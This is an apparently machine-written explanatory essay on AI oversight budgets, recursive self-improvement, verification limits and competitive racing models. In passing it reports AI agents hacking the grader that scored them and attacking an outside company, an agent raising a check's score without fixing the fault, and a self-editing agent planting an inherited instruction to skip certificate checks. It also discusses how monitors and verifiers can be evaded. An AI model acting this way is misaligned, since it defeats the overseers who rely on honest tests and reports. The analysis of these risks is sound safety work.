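# Verification and security budgets in AI development: what happens when oversight is cut while systems are changing

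## What an oversight budget is and what counts as self-modification

An oversight budget is the testing time, staff, computing power and security effort that a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) sets aside for verifying its systems and acting on the results. Verification means gathering evidence, through proof, testing, review or monitoring, that a system does what it should and doesn't do what it shouldn't. Every developer has such a budget, whether or not it is written down, and it competes with the company's other work. This competition is sharpest at companies that make frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability reached so far, because these companies now use their own models to help build the next ones.

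In late 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had to decide how long to study a new model before using it to help build the next one. A frontier model that has just finished training is the best research assistant its maker has ever had, and engineers could put it to work on its successor the same day, but nobody yet knows much about how it behaves. Each week of study is a week without its help, and leading US companies are often only a few months apart, according to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported in Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*. Anthropic chose an experimental waiting period of 14 days, with safety research exempt, according to The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*. A waiting period also involves decisions about who studies the model,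 on which machines, how well it is guarded in the meantime, and whether anyone can say no at the end.

### Four resources and the authority to stop

Testing time buys the chance to see behaviour that a quick look misses. Some problems build up slowly, or across many agents at once (an agent is a model that pursues a goal by taking actions in a loop, using software tools). Anthropic designed part of its monitoring for exactly this kind of gradual problem, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

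Human reviewers judge the cases that software cannot settle. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automated monitoring flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of their activity a week, and about 50 of those reached a person. The number of reviewers a company employs and the time they have determine how many flagged transcripts they read.

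Test runs, experiments on how models fail, and monitors all require computing power, or compute. Anthropic, for example, passes every action of those 30,000 agents through an automated monitor before the action takes effect.

Security protects the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model without its maker's monitoring. Security also keeps a model inside its test environment. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, an outside company. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that they had also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. A score is very weak evidence if the tested system can break into the grader. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security, closed-off test environments and code review as safeguards on internal use.

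All four resources produce findings, but findings change nothing unless somebody has the authority to stop work because of them. At Anthropic, the people with that authority also want the next model. They postponed its pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) from November to January. The company said it would extend the delay if its progress on security and alignment fell short, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's second essay on pacing.

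Amodei's proposals give the tasks of finding problems and halting work to different groups. His September essay describes embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with roughly an employee's access. They would verify that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its models, but they could not halt anything. His November essay gives that power to regulators, who could block both commercial releases and internal training. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, objected that this makes the regulator the single point of failure, since Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could halt it. This is a fair objection to giving regulators that power, but it does not show that a company can do without someone who holds it.

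### Pledges, shares, floors and gates

Companies and legislators describe oversight spending in several similar-sounding ways that differ greatly in how binding they are. A pledge is a promise of future resources. In 2023, for example, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power for research on controlling AI more capable than people. Outsiders can judge a pledge only if the company later publishes what it used.

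According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic gave safety work about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development (R&D) in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, and about 12% of the compute used for the part of R&D that AI drove. Anthropic cautioned that safety research can take a lot of staff time and little compute, so the figure is a poor guide to overall effort. These shares also measure only that week's use and don't commit the company to any share in the following week.

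A floor is a minimum that applies regardless of what else happens, while a gate stops work until the system passes a stated check. The two are easy to confuse when the resource is time. Anthropic's 14 days are a floor because the model may join the research on the fifteenth day whether or not anyone has finished studying it. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend the period, which would make the rule closer to a gate. The January delay also works as a gate, though Anthropic itself decides whether the check has been passed.

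IFP, a policy think tank, has proposed a conditional rule. Policymakers would first specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once a company crossed a threshold, incentives would shift compute and staff from that research to making it safer, or to spreading existing AI capabilities. The share going to safety would then depend on measured risk, so the quality of the measurement would be decisive.

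A manager in a hurry can override any of these devices unless someone else controls it. A budget is protected if the people responsible for speed or product delivery cannot reduce it on their own authority. A modest floor with that protection may be worth more than a generous pledge without it.

### From edited tools to built successors

A capability change is anything that alters what a system can do, including new training, new tools, new permissions or a new model. Self-modification is the narrower case in which AI does some of the changing. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on the subject and found that researchers use similar terms ("self-refine", "self-reward", "self-evolve") for work with very different ambitions.

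In the most modest form of self-modification, an agent edits its own harness, meaning the instructions, tool definitions, memory and stopping rules around the model. The weights stay the same, but the edits can accumulate indefinitely, whereas a model that only corrects a draft answer keeps nothing after the task. In a further form, a model generates data or rewards that engineers use to train it, and the change persists in its weights. A model may also write the code that trains other models, or do the research itself by proposing and testing hypotheses. In the most extreme form, AI builds a successor with no human involved.

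Only the far end counts as recursive self-improvement (RSI) in the strict sense. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines RSI as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says "We are not there yet". Amodei used the term more loosely when he wrote in September that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen" across the industry. He meant a loop in which AI helps to improve the next generation, which then helps to improve the one after, so both statements can be true. The looser sense is more useful for thinking about oversight, with "full" added when people are no longer involved at all.

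Neither sense requires a program to rewrite its own source code, though the word "recursive" suggests it. When Claude writes training code for the next Claude, the Claude that wrote it doesn't change. The successor is a separate set of weights, and it then writes code for a third. Chen and colleagues write that in research of this kind, improvement "compounds across systems, not within one". An inspector who watched a single model for signs of tampering with itself would see nothing unusual, because the loop runs through the company's code repository and training clusters.

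Who validates each change matters as much as what changes. Chen and colleagues distinguish loops in which a person reviews every change, loops in which an automatic signal (such as a test suite) approves changes while people audit the results and control deployment, and closed loops with no human review. Nearly all the papers they surveyed describe the second kind, though they warn that outsiders know only what the leading laboratories publish about their practice. They worry most about a closed loop in which the system also rewrites its evaluator, the mechanism that defines what counts as better, because the standard then changes along with the system being judged.

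### How much AI research AI now does

More than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026 came from Claude, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The company counts lines that reached production and can be traced to Claude. Its leaders have also cited 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, used standard economic models to conclude that the eightfold rise still implies that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. His conclusion assumes that each line is as good as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

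Choosing what to try next in research has proved harder to hand over to AI than writing code. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen badly, showed its models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

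Anthropic's broadest measure is an index of how far AI has automated the company's AI R&D. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, where AI does large chunks of the work under close direction, and none had reached AL5. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, had Claude investigate how each kind of task was done, and had a separate Claude assign the ratings. A company's model grading its own contribution is weak evidence, but the six-month increase is large enough that grading error alone seems unlikely to explain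 it.

In a September 2026 post called *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks of the kind that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Humans direct the system and still set the priorities. OpenAI has set March 2028 as the target date for its next milestone, an AI researcher able to advance the field, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic's percentages count lines and tasks, while OpenAI's milestone concerns the length of a task, so these claims can't be used to rank the two companies.

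Such figures also do not show how much faster the models themselves are improving. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. On 9 November 2026, in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company still judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it declared the threshold met in a stock-market filing, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The two statements do not contradict each other, since the first concerns one model and the second is a forecast, but the earlier finding of no sustained doubling is no longer the company's latest statement on the threshold.

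The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an 11-week investigation. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though this figure is uncertain. Together, the two central estimates imply that AI's contribution alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. That is less than a doubling, but the upper end of the interval implies well over a doubling. This may help explain why METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the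 risk from the company's July models was low but still considered it plausible that they had crossed METR's early-warning threshold.

The 1.9 figure is uncertain for several reasons. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to the study as reported in Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown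 Calls* (2026) reports. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had described public knowledge of the subject as almost wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". METR's access is an improvement on that, though Anthropic set its limits.

### The claim at issue

If AI already speeds up its own development this much, the timing of oversight cuts matters. The claim at issue is that cutting oversight while a system's capabilities are changing is riskier than making the same cut at another time.

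Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define a capability-control gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI(t) is what AI systems can do at time t and C_control(t) is people's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. A new model raises the first term and an oversight cut lowers the second, so a company that does both at once widens the gap from both sides. They add that neither term has an agreed measure, and that a widening gap does not prove control inadequate, since existing safeguards may be stronger than needed.

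The subtraction does not show that a cut is worse while a system is changing, because a cut of a given size widens the gap by the same amount whenever it happens. Timing would matter if, for instance, evidence gathered before a change lost much of its value afterward, or if damage grew faster than the gap.

The "other times" are also hard to find in practice. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A developer working at that pace is nearly always changing its systems' capabilities, so a fair comparison may have to come from industries whose systems stay fixed for years.

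## Why a changed system has to be checked again

A test result is evidence about one system under one set of conditions. A developer that releases a model because tests found no dangerous behaviour is assuming that the released system is the one it tested, and that the conditions of use resemble those of the test. New training makes the first assumption false because it alters the weights. New tools or permissions can make the second false even if the weights stay the same. For example, a model may have deleted no customer files during testing only because it had no access to any. After either kind of change, the developer needs new evidence, because the old result applies only to the system and conditions it tested.

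Some test results remain valid after a system changes. A mechanic who replaces a car's radio doesn't need to retest the brakes, because the two aren't connected. But reusing an old result requires knowing what the change could have affected, and even engineers of conventional machines misjudge that, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. This knowledge is mostly missing for neural networks, because training adjusts a great many weights at once and nobody can reliably trace which behaviours changed. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that even benign fine-tuning (further training with no harmful purpose) can weaken a model's safety.

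Changes also interact. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, argue that a system's behaviour depends jointly on its data, weights and harness, and that changing any one "alters what the other two describe". For example, a harness full of reminders written for a forgetful model may hinder a model with a better memory. Their system, MetaRSI-v1, can edit all three, and it recomputes the signal it learns from after every step that alters capability. They designed this to make self-improvement work, but the argument applies equally to safety. If a developer tests new weights in the old harness and then runs them in a new one, it has not tested the combination it is running.

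The timing of an oversight cut matters partly because many results from earlier checks no longer apply right after a system changes. A cut at that point leaves fewer resources to replace them, whereas a cut while the system stays fixed only slows new results, since the old ones remain valid.

### When the changed system also does the checking

After an ordinary change, a developer can run the old tests on the new version and compare the scores. The comparison works because the tests stayed the same. A system that modifies itself may also write the tests, grade the answers or choose what to change next, so the tests may no longer be a fixed standard. Scores may then rise only because the grading has become more lenient. Pu and colleagues cite work in which the scores used to decide whether to accept an update rose while correctness, judged from outside the system, fell.

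When an AI system selects the next change as well as answering questions, a flaw can affect every later version, including the versions that would have to detect it. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026) on Hyperagents, a design in which one agent edits both a second agent and its own editing procedure. The experimenters planted tasks that used self-signed certificates (digital credentials that no outside authority has confirmed), and the editing agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks outside the planted set, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). Because the experimenters poisoned the benchmark on purpose, the result is weak evidence of how often this happens by accident, but it does show that an inherited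 flaw can outlast the conditions that produced it.

### A machine that demands proof

One response is to allow no change without a mathematical proof that it helps. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that works this way. It has a problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher. It starts with a set of axioms describing its hardware, its initial code, the resources each computation uses and whatever its builders know about the environment. A utility function u defines the goal, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

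The searcher looks for a candidate rewrite together with a proof of one particular claim:

u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep the present code and go on searching)

Once it has both, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher. The right-hand side of the inequality, the value of continuing to search, includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so a small gain today is not enough if waiting is expected to gain more. Schmidhuber concludes from this that every accepted rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms, the utility function and the initial search strategy, and provided that the axioms are consistent.

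Proof search uses the same processor as the rest of the system, and the time it takes lowers the system's utility. Schmidhuber's initial searcher therefore limits the time it spends on each method of writing proofs. Each method has a prior probability P, and in phase i the searcher runs every method with P of at least 2^−i for up to 2^i × P steps. A method with a probability of one in eight gets up to one step in phase 3 and up to 128 in phase 10. After a success, the searcher can spend half its time on methods that build on the one that worked.

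The Gödel machine can cut its own verification budget, and can even delete its proof searcher, but only if it first proves that the cut raises its expected reward. A company can shorten testing to meet a launch date without any such proof.

A proof also depends on its axioms. If they misdescribe the hardware or the world, the proof doesn't apply to the real machine, and a change of hardware would make them out of date. The machine also has to pass up some real improvements because it can't prove that they are improvements. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a machine with limited time will miss many provable ones as well. Schmidhuber points out that some proofs should be easy, such as a proof that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install, whatever the exact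 utility. Improvements that can't be proved did not trouble him, because he thought people can't do much without a proof either. This is the weakest part of his case, since people adopt changes on experimental evidence all the time. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, which describes the design a few years later, acknowledged that no practical implementation yet existed.

### Proving that an equal can be trusted

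Proof faces a deeper difficulty when the system being approved is another reasoner. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which then approve others like themselves, in a repeating pattern like floor tiles. They found that a theorem of logic obstructs the most straightforward way of setting this up.

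Suppose a parent system reasons in a formal theory T (a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference) and acts only when it can prove in T that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same T. The parent cannot prove each of the successor's future actions safe in advance, because the purpose of a successor is to handle situations that the parent has not worked out. Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* poses the problem in its hardest form, where the later versions are far more intelligent than the system reasoning about them. The parent knows only that the successor will have proved in T that any action it takes is safe. To approve the successor, the parent must be able to infer "this action is safe" from "T proves that this action is safe".

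Löb's theorem, from 1955, blocks that step, although it looks harmless. For any statement φ, if T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T can prove φ itself. So T can establish that its proofs of a statement are reliable only if it can already prove that statement. A theory that established this for every statement would prove every statement, including 0 = 1, and would be worthless.

This follows from another of Gödel's results, that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true". If we add to T the assumption that φ is false, the enlarged theory can prove that T does not prove φ. Adding that assumption produces a contradiction exactly when T proves φ, so the enlarged theory has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must then be inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

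A parent can avoid this by using a stronger theory than its child, with an extra axiom stating that the child's theory is reliable. But the grandchild then needs a weaker theory still, so the theories weaken with each generation, which is the reverse of what self-improvement is supposed to achieve. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle but regarded the underlying puzzle as only partly solved. The problem also applies to real computers, which have finite memory. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) extended Löb's theorem to reasoners with limited resources.

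The Gödel machine seems to have the same difficulty. Schmidhuber counts it as an advantage that a proof in favour of one rewrite automatically covers all the later rewrites that follow from it. The proof must then cover what the rewritten searcher will accept, and if that searcher uses the same axioms, the proof needs the step that Löb's theorem blocks. Rewrites that don't change later judgments, such as the faster subroutine, may avoid this problem.

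The theorem limits what a system can prove about its equal from the inside, so a successor may still be trustworthy. People outside the system may have good reasons to trust T, just as mathematicians trust arithmetic without requiring a proof of its consistency from within arithmetic. But they cannot treat a system's approval of its own successor as an independent reason for trust, because that approval rests on the assumptions that were in question.

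### Tests in place of proof

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a program that rewrites itself, like the 2003 Gödel machine, but tries each change and measures the result instead of first proving that the change will help. They argue that such a proof is impossible in practice for most changes. A testing tool tuned to one setup, for instance, may confuse a coding agent in another, even though adding the tool seems certain to help.

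The program starts with a single coding agent, a frozen Claude 3.5 Sonnet model with two tools for running commands and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, it picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a feature and writes it into its own code. The program then tests the resulting agent on 10 tasks from a coding benchmark, and on 50 more if the agent can still edit code. The most promising agents are tested on 200 tasks in total. The program discards agents that can no longer edit code and keeps the rest, including mediocre ones, because a weak version sometimes leads to a strong one. Two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents.

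The score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. When Zhang and colleagues prevented the agent that made the edits from changing, the gains soon tapered off, which suggests that self-modification contributed to the improvement.

Their figures also show that a test result may not hold on other tasks or with another model. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, the best agent scored 38.0%, against 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both. Nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared on the wider test, as one would expect when a search selects agents by their scores on a small fixed set. Changing the model had a larger effect. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the evolved harness scored 59.5%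 on SWE-bench tasks and the starting harness 19.0%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 33.0% and 23.0%. The evolved harness did better with both models, but the gain was about 40 points with Claude and 10 with o3-mini, and a developer who had tested only the original combination could not have known which to expect.

In another reported case from the project, an agent improved its score on a check without fixing the fault the check was meant to detect. This can happen when tests replace proof, because an agent can pass a test without having the quality it is meant to measure, and a search that rewards scores will keep that agent. Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in an isolated environment with a time limit, monitored the code changes and kept the agents' full lineage for review. They found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour, but warned that if a benchmark leaves out safety,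 the loop could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next.

They also prevented the agents from editing the archive or the selection of parents. Other designs let agents edit more. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent make the modification procedure editable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. This leaves little opportunity to check a change before it is used.

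### How missed flaws add up

Tests miss some flaws, so the more often a system changes, the more likely it is that at least one flaw gets through. Suppose, for illustration, that each new generation has a 2% chance of carrying a new flaw that the checks miss. The chance that ten generations in a row are clean is 0.98^10, or about 82%, which leaves about an 18% chance of at least one missed flaw. If a cut in oversight raises the chance per generation to 6%, the chance of at least one missed flaw in ten generations rises to about 46%.

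If a developer checks a system once and then leaves it unchanged, the same cut raises the chance from 2% to 6%. That is an increase of 4 percentage points, compared with 28 in the changing system, and simply subtracting control from capability does not account for the difference. The increase also depends on how long the cut lasts. If it lasts for only one of the ten generations, the changing system's total rises from 18% to about 22%.

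The calculation assumes that the chance is the same in every generation and does not depend on earlier generations. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly, and the result is sensitive to both.

| Assumption | 2% missed per generation | 6% missed per generation |
|---|---|---|
| One check, no later changes | 2% | 6% |
| Ten generations, independent misses | 18% | 46% |
| Ten generations, one blind spot shared by every check | 2%, but all ten flawed | 6%, but all ten flawed |
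| Ten generations, each later round catching half of the inherited flaws | 4% still hidden at the end | 12% still hidden at the end |

For a given average miss rate, shared blind spots make missed flaws less likely to occur at all but more widespread when they do. If the checks always fail together, the chance of at least one missed flaw over ten generations stays at 2%, compared with 18% if they fail independently, but when it happens, every generation has one. Real checks fall somewhere between these two extremes.

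Overlap may also raise the miss rate. Chen and colleagues conclude that when the same weights produce and evaluate the work, errors in the two roles are correlated. They cite research in which rewards tied to a model's confidence over-rewarded its most confident mistakes. A flawed generation that helps check the next one could raise the miss rate further. If the chance of a miss in each generation jumped from 2% to 20% after the first miss, the chance of at least one miss in ten generations would still be 18%, but the expected number of missed flaws would rise from 0.20 to 0.35.

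Later checks can catch flaws that earlier ones missed. If each new round of checks finds half of the flaws inherited from earlier generations, the chance that one remains hidden after the tenth generation falls from 18% to about 4%. Even then, a flaw that arises in the third generation and is found in the eighth can affect the work for five generations. Finding it also requires a check that targets the right thing. In the certificate experiment, further improvement on clean tasks was not enough to remove the inherited instruction.

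Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, sets out formal conditions for judging a series of successors. A better score alone does not establish that a successor is better in use. Lu's conditions include an error budget for the whole run, fresh paired tests of the old and new versions, and a separately justified allowance for the difference between test and deployment. In the example above, keeping the total error below 5% over ten generations would mean allowing about 0.5% for each, a quarter of the original rate.

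Repeating a check can help to reach a low error rate, but only if the repetitions are independent. Lu proves that if a verifier is right at least two times in three, a majority vote of N independent runs is wrong with a probability of at most e^(−N/18), a bound that falls below 1% at 83 runs. Correlated judges do not meet the independence condition, so asking the same model the same question 83 times may add very little.

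### Keeping the verifier out of reach

Chen and colleagues report an argument from security engineering that inputs that influence an agent can also reach any control running inside the agent's own software environment. An agent with enough access could then modify its own guardrails. The proposed remedy is to run the control as a separate program, outside the memory the agent can access. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that later versions of their machine include an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest and halt it.

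Tan and colleagues' MetaRSI-v1 separates the components that change the system from the evaluator that judges the outcome. One component may write only to the data, another only to the harness and a third only to the weights. This separation matters more than usual because the same model plays every model-driven role in the loop, so there is no second model to catch its characteristic mistakes.

A system may try to tamper with its verifier even without permission to edit it, so how well the restriction holds depends on the security around it. The OpenAI agents that tried to hack their grader in July had no permission to do so. A system can also exploit a verifier without altering it. A search that keeps whatever scores well will gradually collect solutions that suit the verifier's weaknesses. The shrinking Polyglot gain may be a mild case of this.

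A verifier that never changes also goes out of date. Chen and colleagues think any fixed benchmark is eventually gamed, and they found at least five independent lines of work in 2026 in which researchers had the evaluator improve alongside the system it judged. They see the main open question of the next two years as whether this avoids the problem of shared errors or only moves it up a level. People can still revise a verifier that is outside the system's reach, but somebody has to check each revision, and people review slowly.

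### When old checks are enough

A developer that repeated its whole test programme after every edit would never finish. Most edits do not need full retesting, and many are small and easy to reverse. When a result is easy to verify, a computer can rerun the check for little more than the cost of computing. Chen and colleagues rank formal verifiers, such as programs that check mathematical proofs, as the most reliable kind of check, followed by tests that run the code, AI judges, and a model's own confidence. With a formal verifier, they write, a system can go through any number of rounds of self-improvement without accepting a false improvement. In practice, systems have improved themselves most where they had stronger checks.

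A small, well-placed check can also help a lot. In one study that Chen and colleagues cite, models criticised their own work for ten rounds with no outside information, and the amount of real change per round fell by 55%. A single verification step in the third round restored progress. In another study they cite, an automated system ran the whole later training of a mid-sized model over several weeks without human involvement. The system detected that its internal score was reaching record highs while its external results stayed flat, and then treated a high internal score as a warning. This is good evidence that automated checking can correct itself, though the system needed an external result for comparison.

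Lu gives a test for whether an old assessment still covers a new version of a system. The new version cannot complete any kind of task that the old one couldn't if it has no access by default that the old one could not have had, and its verifier accepts nothing that the old verifier would have rejected. In a small experiment with programs built from logical operations, changing the editing permissions raised the number of functions the program could reach from 81 to 2,187. A smarter search cut the average number of verifier calls from 1,094 to about 10 without adding to those functions. By this reasoning, a developer should check a new permission more closely than an improvement in efficiency.

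That only partly addresses safety, because Lu's boundary separates what a system can do from what it cannot, but does not measure how often the system does what it can. A hundredfold drop in effort can make an unlikely event routine, even if the system can do nothing new. The size of an edit is also an unreliable guide to its effect, since the instruction to skip certificate checks was a small addition to a prompt.

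The case for reusing and automating checks is strongest where answers are easy to verify, and researchers have concentrated their work there. Tan and colleagues counted 55 working self-improvement loops across 22 fields. Of these, 53 verified results with an executable test, an exact answer, a simulation or the reproduction of a known result. Only one relied on expert judgment with no answer key, and it handled a narrow legal task. Many questions that safety assessors have to settle also have no answer key, such as whether a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it.

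## Why competition pushes developers to cut oversight

A company that checks its AI systems pays immediately for salaries and computing time, and it launches later. If the checks work, they prevent an accident, but that benefit is hard to show in a budget meeting. Suppose a round of testing costs $5 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The expected saving is $10 million, twice the cost of the testing. But if the company would bear only 30% of the damage and other people would bear the rest, its own expected saving is $3 million, so skipping the test looks profitable. A manager who skips it will also see no accident 98 times in 100, and may conclude that the test would have been a waste.

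Competition increases the pressure to cut oversight, which even a monopoly would face. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that speed is worth more to a company that rivals might overtake. The first company to reach the market may gain a reputation, data, hardware, talent and customers who find it hard to switch. A company that cuts safety, security or impact evaluation to move faster improves its own expected position and worsens its rivals', which gives them a reason to cut too.

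### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this competition with a small mathematical model. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

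A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more than corner-cutting, because capability varies widely compared with the one point a team could gain by dropping all precautions.

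In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose n teams have all chosen the same safety level s, so each has a 1/n chance of winning, and one team considers lowering its level by a small amount ε.

- The cut raises its score by ε and its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected gain is ε × se/μ.
- With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now less likely to succeed by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

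The team keeps cutting as long as the gain exceeds the loss. They balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(ne),

or total safety if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone.

With μ = e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams each choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Starting from total safety, a team that cuts its level by 0.01 gains 0.01 from a better chance of winning, whether it has one rival or four. It loses 0.005 with one rival but only 0.002 with four, because with more rivals it is less likely to be the team whose AI fails.

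The cuts also gain the teams nothing collectively, because all of them cut equally and each has the same chance of winning as it would have at total safety. With two teams, the expected payoff to each falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and with five it falls from 0.2 to 0.04. The teams in this model suffer any disaster themselves, so the result doesn't depend on harm falling on outsiders. Adding outsiders would make the outcome worse for society without changing the teams' incentives.

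The size of the effect depends heavily on e, and e = 1 is an extreme value for commercial rivals. At e = 0.5, two teams choose total safety and five choose a safety level of 0.4. Teams cut safety only when ne is greater than μ, so a few companies that could tolerate each other's success might not cut it at all. Nobody has measured e or μ for AI companies, so the model is more useful for understanding the direction of each factor's effect than for forecasting.

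### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. The table shows the results of their formulas for teams with enmity 1.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
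| Five teams, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut precautions, and the danger comes from races in which all the teams happen to be weak. When teams also know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and has safety level s. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety level to just below s − Δ, which would then be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. It stays back only if s is no higher than Δ/e, so a smaller lead forces the leader to cut safety to avoid being overtaken. At enmity 1 and a lead of 0.1, the highest safety level the leader can keep is 0.1.

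The no-information case seemed realistic in 2013, because research groups knew their resources but had little idea how hard AI would be to build. Frontier companies now compare benchmark scores in public and are often only months apart. This looks more like the dangerous case on the right of the table.

That conclusion rests on an assumption that the highest score always wins, by however little. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced it with a chance of winning that rises with the size of the lead. For two competitors with performance levels k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

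e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant (about 2.718) and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 73% when m is 10 and almost certainty when m is 100. Public information still has two opposite effects. Competitors who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close slash their precautions. Only in very decisive races does the second effect win out, and otherwise public information is safer than private. The same article found that the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's precautions matter to the overall risk. This bears on AI, since a company that comes second still has a powerful model. Emery-Xu and his co-authors had states and military technology in mind, so the results carry over to companies only by analogy.

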